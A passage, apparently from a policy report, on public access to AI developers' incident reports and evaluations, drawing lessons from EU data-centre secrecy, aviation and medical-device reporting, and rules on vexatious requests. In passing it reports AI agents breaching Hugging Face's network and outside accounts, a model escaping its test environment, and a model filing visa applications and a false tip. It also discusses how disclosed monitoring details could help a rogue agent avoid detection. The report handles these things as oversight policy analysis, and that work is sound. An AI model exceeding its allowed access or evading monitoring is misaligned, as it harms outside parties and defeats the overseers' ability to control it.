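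The Commission's draft of December 2023 provided for publication in aggregated form but did not declare each site's data confidential. In January 2024 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed a paragraph declaring it confidential and naming the same two access laws as the final clause. Microsoft proposed identical wording. In April 2026, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) revealed in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that the Commission had adopted the text almost word for word. *Copy, paste, govern*, a joint study by AlgorithmWatch and Corporate Europe Observatory, found that the regulation's stated reason for the clause also closely followed the industry draft.

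The companies did not get everything they wanted. DIGITALEUROPE had also asked the Commission and member states to erase each site's data within two years, which would have left nothing to request after that. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, an analysis by British barristers, says that the Commission consulted widely and received more than 100 submissions. But the purpose of the clause is clear, since DIGITALEUROPE wrote that it was concerned about publication "in response to access requests from competitors and NGOs".

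Microsoft gave commercial and security reasons for confidentiality in its submission, which Landmark Chambers quote. It argued that rivals could use figures on electricity and traffic to see where demand was growing and where to invest, and that attackers could use a site's total bandwidth to work out how much traffic they needed to knock it offline. The bandwidth argument is specific and plausible, and an authority applying a harm test might well have accepted it, but it does not apply to figures on water use. Landmark Chambers point out that the security arguments covered only some of the data, and that the Commission did not rely on the security exception.

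Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the Aarhus Convention, said he could not recall anything comparable. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, found it clearly in breach. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection, and Landmark Chambers made the same point based on the Slovak finding and the Dutch pesticide ruling. The European Commission justified the clause in the regulation itself, on the grounds that the directive protects business secrets and requires the database to be public only in aggregated form. That is a reason to keep some figures off the database's public pages, but not to exempt every figure from requests.

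The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An official added that the Commission had analysed the feedback and adopted a text reflecting it, "as per usual practice". Microsoft said it supported greater transparency while protecting confidential business information. DIGITALEUROPE did not respond. According to people close to the matter, the Commission also feared that operators would stop reporting if each site's figures became public.

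Only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported by then, so compliance was low even with secrecy. It might have been lower without it. But operators have a legal duty to report, and governments can enforce a duty without promising secrecy.

In early 2025 a senior Commission official also emailed national authorities to stress that the clause obliged them to keep each site's information confidential. The effect may spread, since AlgorithmWatch reports that technology companies in Germany have cited "harmonization" with the EU rules when lobbying for secrecy there.

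The dispute has grown since April 2026, when the Commission drafted new rules that largely kept the clause. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reported that 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May asking it to delete the wording. In September the Commission presented a label that will grade data centres from A to G starting next summer. DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers* noted that a two-month scrutiny period would follow. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that the label shows efficiency ratios, which conceal how much power and water each site uses. A huge data centre can earn a good efficiency grade and still strain the local water supply.

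Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch nonprofit newsroom, had spent a year trying to get the underlying figures. For *Data Centre Silence* (2026), its reporters filed freedom of information requests in all 27 member states and asked the Commission for a sample of the database. At the end of September, Lighthouse Reports complained to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee, which was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible. Another requester, Papaevangelou, tried to meet the Commission's objections by asking only for anonymised figures for each site.

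On 3 December, journalists published their own estimates. In *Revealed*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) described a database of around 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 countries, which they and their partners built from planning documents, commercial sources, company statements and satellite images. They estimated that Europe's existing data centres cause about 17 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year. Irion called it a scandal that journalists had to do this work when the authorities already held the data.

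The emissions rule might help requesters with only part of the database. Waste heat and backup generator exhaust are released on site, so those figures look like information on emissions. Electricity use is less certain, because the emissions it causes usually occur at a power station and depend on how the power was generated. Water intake is not obviously an emission either. For the electricity and water figures, requesters will probably have to rely on the ordinary weighing of interests, which the clause does not allow.

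The directive favoured publication, but one paragraph in the detailed rules reversed this for the authorities' files. Legislators who want to protect a right to request information in an AI law should therefore prohibit regulators from creating class exemptions in secondary rules.

### Crash reports without the story

US regulators allow more limited secrecy for automated vehicles. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and it publishes the data. Companies can claim confidentiality for the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. They cannot claim it for the other entries, such as the month, the city or the severity of any injuries.

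Tesla used this option to withhold its narratives from the data released during 2025, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published its own. *The Washington Post* sued the agency for the withheld information, and Tesla asked the court that year to keep it secret, arguing that competitors could use it to compare successive versions of its technology.

With the narratives removed, a reader can count Tesla's crashes but often can't tell whether a Tesla hit a stationary van or the van reversed into the Tesla. Without version numbers, outsiders can't check whether a software update fixed a recurring fault. The remaining entries are still useful because they let outsiders see that crashes happened, which is more than they can learn from the incident reports that AI developers will file in California.

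Waymo's choice is also evidence against Tesla's claim. If a direct competitor publishes the kind of information a company wants to withhold and continues to operate, an official should be slower to accept that publication would do serious harm. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a company with a better record has more to gain from openness. An AI regulator could make similar comparisons, since developers differ in what they publish about evaluations and incidents.

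An AI law could copy the crash database's list of fixed entries but choose the entries more carefully. They should include the facts that matter to other people, such as what the model did and to whose systems. Companies could then claim secrecy only for technical details that explain how the model works.

### An effects rule for AI

Such a list would be a step towards an AI version of the emissions rule. Legislation could bar developers and regulators from using commercial confidentiality to withhold information about a model's actual or foreseeable effects on people and organisations outside the developer. This information would include the dates, what the model did, the kinds of systems and data it reached, the number of people affected, and enough evidence to check the developer's account.

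The justification would be similar to the one for pollution, because a company may keep its methods secret but may not withhold information about their effects on others. The rule would give access only to the information in a developer's logs about those effects.

In the July breach, the rule would cover the agents' actions inside Hugging Face's network, the four accounts on other services, and the datasets and credentials they obtained. OpenAI could not withhold these facts on the ground that they revealed the abilities of an unreleased model. It could still protect the model's architecture and training methods, as the pesticide makers could protect their manufacturing processes. The rule would also clearly cover the 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted and its false tip in Philadelphia. The spreadsheet task of 8 May, when an OpenAI agent failed to break through network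 restrictions, would fall outside the rule because it affected nobody else. A request about it would go through the ordinary harm test and weighing.

It is less clear whether "effects" covers OpenAI's early alerts. A strict reading would exclude the date when staff first noticed something odd, because that is a fact about the company rather than an effect on others. Yet a late response gave the agents more time. After the *Greenpeace* ruling, legislators should not rely on the word "effects" to cover such dates, but could name the dates of detection and containment in the rule.

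The emissions rule in the EU directive would need two changes to work for AI. It sets aside the protection of personal data as well as commercial secrets, which makes sense for factory emissions but not for a hacked account. An effects rule for AI should require developers to disclose numbers and categories but not victims' names. The word "foreseeable" would also need a limit, because a general-purpose model could foreseeably affect almost anyone, and a rule covering every possible effect would soon cover every fact about the model. The *Bayer CropScience* test, which excludes purely hypothetical emissions and is based on realistic conditions of use, is a reasonable starting point.

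That test leaves open what counts as "use" of an internal model. The General Court's 2018 decision on glyphosate suggests that a developer could keep the test results of an unreleased model secret, because outsiders encounter only the finished product. The July breach undermines that reasoning, since the prototype reached other companies' systems before its release. An effects rule should therefore count running a model inside the company, including during evaluations, as use.

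The strongest objection to requiring developers to disclose an incident's effects is that they would have a reason not to investigate. A company that never works out how many people an agent affected has no figure to disclose. Governments deal with the same problem in pollution by requiring factories to measure what they release, and a rule on disclosing effects would need a similar duty to investigate.

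### Evaluations that could help an attacker

The emissions rule in the EU directive overrides commercial confidentiality but not public security, and an effects rule for AI should do the same. Otherwise a person could demand the exact commands an AI agent used to break into a company, since those commands are part of what it did to others.

The law should state explicitly the grounds for withholding such material. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy had refused to release maps showing how far an explosion at a naval base in Washington State could reach, relying on an exemption for records about internal personnel rules and practices. The US Supreme Court held that the exemption did not cover the maps, however dangerous their release might be, and that the government would have to use another exemption or seek a change in the law. If an AI law had no security exemption,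 officials would be tempted to stretch its commercial exemption in the same way.

An exemption for all "security evaluations" would be far too broad. The file for a hacking test might contain working attack code, the names of unrepaired flaws, and prompts that get past a model's safeguards, all of which could directly help an attacker. It might also contain the date, the model version, the number of runs, the overall success rate and which safeguards were on. Most of this would help a researcher or a customer much more than an attacker. An official who went through the file item by item could withhold the dangerous material and release the rest on the same day.

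Attack details also become less useful to attackers over time. OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software on 6 July. Publishing the details that day would have exposed every JFrog customer that had not updated, but the case for secrecy would be weaker once most customers had installed a repair. Security researchers commonly agree to wait about 90 days before publishing a flaw, and a request law could similarly make a refusal expire unless the developer gave reasons for renewing it.

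If a model gave correct instructions for a dangerous step in growing a virus, those instructions will still be dangerous years later, because nobody can repair a human body the way a company repairs software. A requester could reasonably receive the success rate, the type of test and a comparison with experts, but not the questions and answers, which a law should allow officials to withhold indefinitely.

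The difficult decision is whether to release summary scores. If a test found that a company's safeguards failed to stop a third of dangerous requests, publishing the figure would help criminals choose which model to try first. It would also alert hospitals, schools and legislators to the poor safeguards, and companies might fix them sooner if customers knew. When a model is already on the market, attackers can test the safeguards themselves, so secrecy mainly keeps everyone else uninformed. Attackers can't test an internal model this way, and publishing a high score on a hacking test could make its weights a target for thieves. In that case, officials might release a range instead of the exact score, or wait until the company had strengthened its protections.

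Someone other than the developer has to check claims of confidentiality or security against the unredacted file. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling already requires this for trade secrets in automated decisions. The reviewer also needs enough technical knowledge to distinguish details that could be used in an attack from a description that is only alarming. The reviewer could state publicly whether each refusal on security grounds was justified, as METR may do for Anthropic's redactions.

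### Harmless answers that add up

In arguing for secrecy, DIGITALEUROPE wrote that rivals could work out what hardware and services a cloud provider uses from the number of racks in a data centre, and that the risk grows when all the figures are available together. Reviewing each figure separately cannot easily address this combined risk. Intelligence agencies have long made a similar claim, often known as the mosaic argument. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the US Supreme Court accepted that a foreign intelligence service could piece together secrets from details that seem trivial alone.

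A developer can have sound security grounds for refusing a question even when the answer would be of little use alone. One answer might reveal that the developer's monitoring tool checks only some of its agents' actions, another the hours when staff respond to alerts, and a third the types of behaviour that trigger alerts. A person who had all three answers, or a rogue agent that could read them, would know when and how to avoid detection.

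Any fact could be combined with others to reveal a secret, so the harm test would be worthless if an official could refuse a request merely by mentioning that possibility. An authority should have to describe the secret, identify the other facts and say where somebody could get them. If describing these details publicly would do the damage, the authority can give them to the reviewer in private. PTC's attempt to protect its clinical report as a whole failed partly because it did not provide this kind of explanation.

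The data-centre estimates weaken the argument in that setting. If journalists and a few nonprofit partners could estimate the footprint of thousands of sites from public material and satellite images, a rich competitor could do the same. Secrecy then keeps accurate figures mainly from residents and researchers. An authority should therefore compare a proposed answer with what people can already find out. Releasing official figures could still do harm, since exact numbers on traffic or hardware could reveal more than an outsider can infer.

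Anonymised data, which Papaevangelou requested, may protect confidentiality in some cases but not others. A reader could easily identify the largest data centre in a small country by its electricity use alone. Readers could identify a developer from an unusual AI incident in the same way, including in California's annual summaries.

An authority does not need to know who is asking to guard against answers that reveal sensitive information when combined. Anyone can read a published answer, so the danger depends on the total information released, not on how much any one person requested. A public log of past answers would let officials check each new request against everything already disclosed, while requesters stayed anonymous. Researchers could also use it to find existing answers. If developers answered requests directly, each would have to keep its own log and the regulator would have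 to compare them, because answers from different companies could together reveal a weakness in software they share.

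## Whether open access makes incident reports less candid

Developers can also object that open access would make incident reports less useful. If anyone can obtain a report, its writers will expect plaintiffs, rivals and journalists to read it, and may leave out what investigators most need. An engineer might record that a model escaped its test environment but omit that colleagues had dismissed two earlier alerts.

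If the public had open access to incident reports, developers might write less about the incidents they know of, report fewer of them to the government, or run fewer of the tests that reveal them. The evidence and the remedy differ for each. Companies already have reason to fear other readers, especially courts, so the effect of open access depends on how much a public right to ask would add to that fear.

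### Writing less

The clearest evidence that companies write less comes from cybersecurity. After a data breach, a company usually hires forensic investigators to find out how the attackers got in. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how lawyers influence that work. It draws on interviews with companies' security teams, breach lawyers, investigators, insurers and brokers, according to *The Cyberlaw Podcast* (Baker, 2022).

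Lawyers often direct the investigation, hoping that legal privilege will keep its findings out of court. Judges have been sceptical, so lawyers have restricted what investigators write down. Mondaq's *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* gives Wolff's estimate that up to 95% of breaches produce no written forensic report. Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes legal advice to consider having no report at all. The 95% figure is only an estimate, but lawyers described the practice themselves. OpenAI used a similar arrangement after the Hugging Face breach.

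These companies feared discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. They were not worried about freedom of information requests, which private American companies do not have to answer. Secrecy clauses like California's block public records requests, but someone suing a developer could still ask a court for the company's own copy of a report, so developers keep much of their incentive to write less.

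Schwarcz and colleagues propose a narrower protection, described in Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). A new privilege would shield a company's response to an incident from discovery, and the company could not waive it. The privilege would not cover precautions taken before the incident, so plaintiffs could still prove carelessness. Courts would have to decide when the response began. The privilege might or might not cover OpenAI's notes on the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which came before the main attack on Hugging Face.

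### What studies of freedom of information found

Critics of freedom of information laws say the laws make civil servants less candid, and call this the "chilling effect". Three British inquiries examined the claim. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London's Constitution Unit, in *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), interviewed officials, surveyed requesters and studied press coverage. They found little evidence that the Act had damaged record-keeping. Officials tended to think that having no record of a decision was riskier than having to release one. The interviews could reveal changes that officials noticed and were willing to discuss, but were less likely to reveal deliberate gaps in the records, because officials would have had to admit to unprofessional conduct.

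The House of Commons Justice Committee reviewed the Act in 2012. Some former ministers and senior officials told it that people had become less frank in writing, but the committee could not conclude with any certainty that the Act had caused this. Because it collected testimony and did not compare files from before and after the Act, it could establish that senior people believed in the effect but not whether records had got worse.

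The government-appointed Independent Commission on Freedom of Information reported in 2016 that the Freedom of Information Act was generally working well, but it recommended stronger protection for internal policy discussions. The commission relied on submissions and witnesses, so its recommendation was based more on judgment than on measurement of the risk to candour.

In *Behind the Screens* (2022), the UK's Information Commissioner found that ministers and officials at the health department had extensively used private email and messaging apps during the pandemic. This shows that official business can move where it is hard to find, but not whether people did this to avoid information requests or because the apps were convenient.

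The US Federal Reserve provides a better test. In 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that staff had kept verbatim transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. This let researchers compare what members said before and after they knew their words would be made public. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared newer members with experienced ones, since newcomers have more reason to worry about their reputations. It found that newcomers prepared more thoroughly after the change but also became more conformist.

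A central bank's meetings are very different from an AI laboratory's incident log, and the public knew who was speaking in them. But the finding suggests that openness may make incident reports more careful while discouraging engineers from writing that a manager was wrong. Removing the names of junior staff before release would reduce that pressure without hiding what happened.

### How aviation divides the problem

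On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

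The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded a confidential channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and asked NASA to run it because NASA does not police pilots. Anyone may file a report. NASA removes identifying details, publishes selected accounts in a searchable database and destroys the originals, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. A journalist can read what happened but cannot get the reporter's name from NASA, which no longer has it.

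Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not seek reports made to NASA or use them to punish anyone. It can still find a person at fault for a violation it learns of from another source, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person had no violations in the previous five years, and they reported it to NASA within 10 days. Accidents, crimes and lack of competence do not qualify, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

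NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million. These figures show that people trust the system enough to use it, but they don't isolate the effect of confidentiality, since pilots also file because a report may save their licence. NASA does not verify the accounts, according to *ASRS Database Online*, so readers can use them to identify hazards but not to calculate how often those hazards occur.

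The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, to give copies of the records it receives to members of the public who request them. Exceptions include trade secrets and cockpit recordings, although the board publishes the relevant parts of transcripts. It also places factual information about each accident in a public docket.

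To address fear of lawsuits, the law limits how plaintiffs can use the board's work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), no part of the board's accident report is admissible in a civil action for damages, though courts may admit the investigators' factual reports. Companies that take part in an investigation must certify that they are not doing so on behalf of claimants or insurers. These rules do not guarantee candour. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* acknowledges that surviving crew members may hold back because admitting an error can have severe consequences.

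Aviation also provides the strongest evidence that openness can reduce reporting. In the 1990s airlines let the FAA inspect data from their flight recorders but would not let it take copies, because the agency might have had to release them under a freedom of information request. In 1996 Congress prohibited the FAA from releasing voluntarily provided safety information if disclosure would discourage people from providing it. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) put the ban into effect over the objections of newspapers and press freedom groups.

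One opponent of confidentiality argued in *FAA Information Must Remain Public* that mechanics and others had reported defects for at least forty years without being promised it. The FAA agreed that it had received a lot of information without protection and expected this to continue, but said airlines would still withhold their flight data. Both arguments are plausible, since a single defect report reveals far less than a continuous record of every flight. An AI developer might likewise be willing to describe an escape attempt but refuse to hand over its complete logs.

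Some commenters wanted the FAA to make reporting compulsory. The agency replied that companies that must report tend to supply exactly what the rule requires "and nothing more".

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions connected with their medical devices, usually within 30 days. It publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, which names the product and its maker but not the patient. Under FDA rules, filing a report is not in itself an admission that the device caused the harm. Federal law also keeps hospitals' reports, but not manufacturers', out of most civil lawsuits.

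The FDA publishes reports of medical device incidents and still receives more than two million a year. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of them under their legal duty. However, the FDA warns that reports may be incomplete, inaccurate, late or biased. Nobody can use them to calculate a failure rate, because many events go unreported and the database does not show how many devices are in use. Everhart and colleagues (2025) found in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* that about 9% of more than four million manufacturer reports arrived over six months after the company learned of the event.

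Secrecy has not solved these problems either. Until 2019 the FDA let some manufacturers report familiar problems in summaries that did not appear in MAUDE, its public database. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Kaiser Health News, 2019) revealed that MAUDE showed 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone through the hidden channel. The FDA then closed the programme and published the old reports. The case is weak evidence about candour, because manufacturers had to report either way and the summaries took less work. But the secrecy meant that a surgeon who checked the public database would have badly underestimated the problem.

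### Volunteered information and legal duties

Article 4(4)(g) of the Aarhus Convention lets authorities protect information that people volunteer, but not if the supplier was "under or capable of being put under a legal obligation" to provide it (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office text).

The case for secrecy is weaker when reporting is mandatory. If an authority publishes what a volunteer told it in confidence, that person may stop reporting, but a company with a legal duty to report cannot lawfully stop. A separate exception can still protect the company's genuine trade secrets. Legislators who make incident reports compulsory but exempt them all from disclosure, as California did, therefore need a reason other than the risk of discouraging voluntary reports.

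The exception in Article 4(4)(g) also does not cover suppliers "capable of being put under" a legal obligation to provide the information. Parliament could in theory oblige anyone to report anything, so a literal reading would leave the exception with almost no use. A more workable test is whether the authority already had the power to demand the information. The European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, and used that power in August 2026. If an AI law copied Article 4(4)(g), developers could therefore seldom rely on it for material they had volunteered to the AI Office. In the United States, NIST has no general power to make developers report incidents, so voluntary reports to it would have a better claim to protection.

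Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can protect volunteered information, it must find that disclosure would inhibit people from providing that type of information, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected*. This test addresses the candour objection directly, but the main evidence for such a finding may be companies' own threats to stop sharing. An AI regulator applying a similar test should ask whether developers had shared similar information without protection, as the mechanics had.

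A legal duty to report does not guarantee full reports, because companies use loopholes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* summarises a study by Kesari (2023) of state laws that required companies to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report thefts of encrypted data even when the thief had also taken the key. The law has to specify what a report must contain, and regulators need the power to ask for more.

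### Testing less

A developer cannot report a dangerous behaviour that it never looked for. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip risk assessments, or do them badly, if the duty to report applies only when they carry one out and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. This incentive exists even if only a regulator reads the results. Public access would strengthen it, because customers and rivals could also see poor results.

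Some cybersecurity lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they had tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. For AI, the obvious remedy is to require developers to run a minimum set of tests, whether or not they expect bad results. Arnold and Llerena also favour regular reporting over reports tied to a model's release, because a release date encourages companies to rush.

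Companies that volunteer information, such as test results, attract more scrutiny and bad headlines than those that cooperate less, which is unfair. A right to request information could reduce this difference if it covered whether a developer had run a test as well as the result. Requesters could then ask every company the same question, and a developer that had not tested its model for deception would have to say so.

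### Near misses and safe harbours

The objection that open access makes reports less candid is strongest for near misses, because they have no victim who could report them if the developer doesn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a medical estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events, and notes a consensus that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

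Safe harbours, which GovAI wants governments to pilot, could make developers more willing to report incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests shielding developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages if they participated in good faith. A safe harbour can protect a company in several ways, and how much the public loses depends on the type of protection.

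| What the law limits | Example from aviation | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's power to punish | The FAA waives penalties for some inadvertent violations that people report to NASA | Some deterrence, but no information |
| Use of a report in court | Plaintiffs cannot use the accident board's report in a damages action | One piece of evidence, though they can still read the report |
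| Public access | The FAA keeps airlines' volunteered flight data confidential | The information itself |

An AI law could offer the protections in the first two rows without the third. A developer that promptly reported a near miss would avoid a fine for an inadvertent breach, and nobody could use the report against it in court, but anyone could request a copy with staff names removed. As in aviation, the protections should exclude deliberate violations and events that harmed outsiders. Developers could object that even an inadmissible report would show a plaintiff which documents to demand. That is a serious concern after a harmful incident, but a near miss seldom injures anyone who could sue. Rivals and customers would still read the report, so the law might also let developers delay its release until they had fixed the fault.

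The confidential aviation system would be harder to copy. NASA, which runs it, also ran a version for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Anonymity would protect developers less than it protects pilots, because there are so few developers. The waiver of penalties would be worth less to AI engineers, who have no licence to lose. They would instead need protection from their employers and a place to report outside the company.

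Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information privately on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, although the Future of Life Institute found that details of how they use the agreement were unclear. The agreement could let one laboratory warn another, which airlines had no system for doing in 1974. But a company like Hugging Face would receive a warning only if a developer chose to pass it on. A regulator could fill that gap by publishing a short description of each near miss without naming the developer, and releasing the full report on request once the fault was fixed.

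## Vexatious, commercial and machine-written requests

If anyone can ask questions, some people will waste the time of whoever has to answer. One person could send the same question 50 times, and a data company could use software to file thousands of requests. Freedom of information laws limit such requests without making people show that they have a stake in the information, but officials often need to know something else about the requester to apply those limits.

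| Tool | Grounds for refusing or charging | What officials need to know about the requester |
|---|---|---|
| Vexatious requests (UK Freedom of Information Act, section 14(1)) | The burden or distress is out of proportion to the request's value | Often their earlier requests and letters |
| Repeated requests (section 14(2)) | The same person recently asked for much the same information | Whether it is the same person |
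| "Manifestly unreasonable" requests (Aarhus Convention and UK environmental regulations) | The request is clearly excessive or abusive | Nothing, if the objection is to the cost |
| Cost ceiling (section 12) | Finding the information would take more than 18 or 24 hours | Nothing, unless officials combine several requests |
| Fees by type of use (US Freedom of Information Act) | Commercial users pay for more of the work | Their purpose, to set the fee |

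### Vexatious requests

In the leading British case, Alan Dransfield sent Devon County Council a short request for the results of tests on a footbridge's lightning protection. The council had already received many letters and requests from him on related subjects, and refused this one as vexatious. Dransfield argued that his earlier requests should count only if they had "infected" the new one. Local Government Lawyer reported that the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2015 because it would have meant adding words to the Act. Lady Justice Arden started from the view that a vexatious request has no reasonable foundation, meaning there is no good reason to think the information would be of value to the requester or the public.

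The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, has turned the Dransfield judgments into advice for officials. Three of its guidance pages, *What does vexatious mean*, *How do we consider burden, motive and harassment* and *Does the value and purpose of the request justify its impact*, lead to these steps:

1. Look for an alternative to refusal, such as helping the person to narrow the request.
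2. Assess the burden from the number, pattern, duration and breadth of the person's requests.
3. Consider the person's motive and any harassment of staff.
4. Consider what value the information would have and whether the request has a serious purpose.
5. Weigh that value against the disruption, taking into account the history and any mistakes by the authority that led to the request.

Extreme cases are easy to recognise. According to a First-tier Tribunal judgment, Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service refused 32 requests from one person, who had asked for things such as details of its IT storage capacity and a copy of a television documentary. In Ireland, the Office of the Information Commissioner's *2025 saw further increases in use of Freedom of Information* describes 11 requests to one public body in four days, which the commissioner found to be part of an unreasonable pattern. Once a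 British authority has told someone their requests are vexatious, it can stop replying to similar ones if another refusal notice would be pointless.

Officials rarely use the rule. The Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) cover 39 central government bodies, which received 20,592 requests between January and March. They refused 158 as vexatious and 50 as repeated, about 1% of the total. These figures record only the first decision, so they don't show how many refusals reviewers later overturned. The nearest published rate is in the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Open Update* (2026), which reports that the commissioner found at least partly for the requester in 77% of decisions in 2025–26. But that figure covers every kind of refusal, and people appealed only 1% of requests.

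The Dransfield test could cause trouble in an AI law because it counts persistence against people. Somebody who has pestered a developer for two years about its test environments might be the first to ask the right question about an escape. The fifth step gives that person some protection, since a developer that had answered evasively would have a weaker case for refusing. The test also lets officials infer a requester's motive from earlier letters and take it into account, even though a no-interest rule stops them from demanding a reason. An AI law would be safer if it let developers refuse requests because of burden or harassment, but not motive.

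### Manifestly unreasonable requests

The Aarhus Convention lets an authority refuse a "manifestly unreasonable" request but doesn't define the phrase. It also lets an authority take up to two months instead of one to answer a large or complex request, so UNECE's guide concludes that size and complexity alone don't make a request manifestly unreasonable.

The UK's Environmental Information Regulations also use the words "manifestly unreasonable". British judges treat the test as close to the one for vexatious requests, and ask much the same questions about burden and value. However, an authority that finds an environmental request manifestly unreasonable must still presume in favour of disclosure, and can refuse only if the public interest in refusing outweighs that in answering. Section 14 has no public interest test of its own, as the ICO explained in 2015.

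In *Craven*, a case heard alongside Dransfield's, the Upper Tribunal accepted that an authority could refuse a single environmental request on cost alone. The environmental regulations set no fixed ceiling, so the authority must justify a refusal by weighing the cost against the importance of the information. That test would suit questions about a serious AI incident better than a fixed number of hours. METR and Redwood's study of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing credits, so a request requiring similar work would exceed any ordinary ceiling, however important the answer was.

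### Cost ceilings and combined requests

Under section 12 of the Freedom of Information Act, an authority can refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600 for central government or £450 for most other bodies. Officials estimate how long it would take to check whether they hold the information, locate it, retrieve it and extract it. They value each hour at £25, so the limits equal 24 and 18 hours. If the estimate is over the limit, they must still try to help the person narrow the request. Time spent deciding what to withhold and redacting it doesn't count. The government once proposed to include it, and campaigners objected that this would block complex or contentious requests, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Campaigners attack plan to include 'thinking time' in FOI cost calculations*.

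To stop people splitting a large request into small ones, an authority can add up the cost of requests for similar information made within 60 working days by one person or by people working together. mySociety (2026), a British charity that runs a website for making requests, notes that authorities may interpret the rule broadly if the requests share a theme. Someone can avoid the rule by filing every three months, just outside that period.

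Cost is a far more common ground for refusal than vexatiousness. Cabinet Office figures for the first quarter of 2026 include 2,196 refusals on cost, about 14 times the number for vexatious requests. Guido Fawkes' *Whitehall becomes even more secretive under Labour* (2026), a post on a partisan political blog that reproduces official data, reports that cost refusals rose 45% between 2024 and 2025. In the science and technology department, which includes the AI Security Institute, they rose from 46 to 244.

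A ceiling on search time treats every requester the same, without judging their character. But it can reward poor record-keeping, since a developer whose logs are hard to search can honestly estimate that a search would take weeks. An AI law could prevent this by basing the estimate on a reasonably organised archive. It could also set a higher ceiling for incidents that affected outsiders. Developers can also have their own models search the records, so if they count only staff hours, an 18-hour ceiling would cover much more searching than it does in a county council.

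### Fees by type of use

US federal agencies charge commercial users for search and review, but give ordinary requesters two free hours of searching and 100 free pages. An agency can combine requests if it reasonably believes that someone has split them to avoid the charges.

Modest fees can discourage many requests, including useful ones. After Ireland introduced a €15 charge in 2003, its information commissioner found that requests for non-personal information had fallen by about three-quarters. Ireland later dropped the charge. Fifteen euros is negligible to an AI company that wants to learn about a rival, so a flat fee mainly keeps out people with less money and less at stake. Charging commercial users the full cost of the work is fairer, although it relies on people describing their purpose honestly. A developer that made its request through someone else would save only the fee.

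### Abuse of data access rights

The GDPR has its own rule on misuse, which private companies already apply. Under Article 12(5), an organisation can refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or charge a reasonable fee for it, but it has to prove that the request meets that description.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "excessive" narrowly. In January 2025 it considered the case of a man who had sent Austria's data protection authority 77 complaints in about 20 months. The authority wanted to refuse to deal with him because of the number. The Court held that the number alone was not enough and that the authority had to show an abusive intention.

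In March 2026 the Court decided a case about only one request. A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and less than two weeks later asked for a copy of his data. The company refused, citing published accounts alleging that he habitually signed up to newsletters, asked for his data and then claimed compensation. He insisted that his request was legitimate and sought at least €1,000 in compensation.

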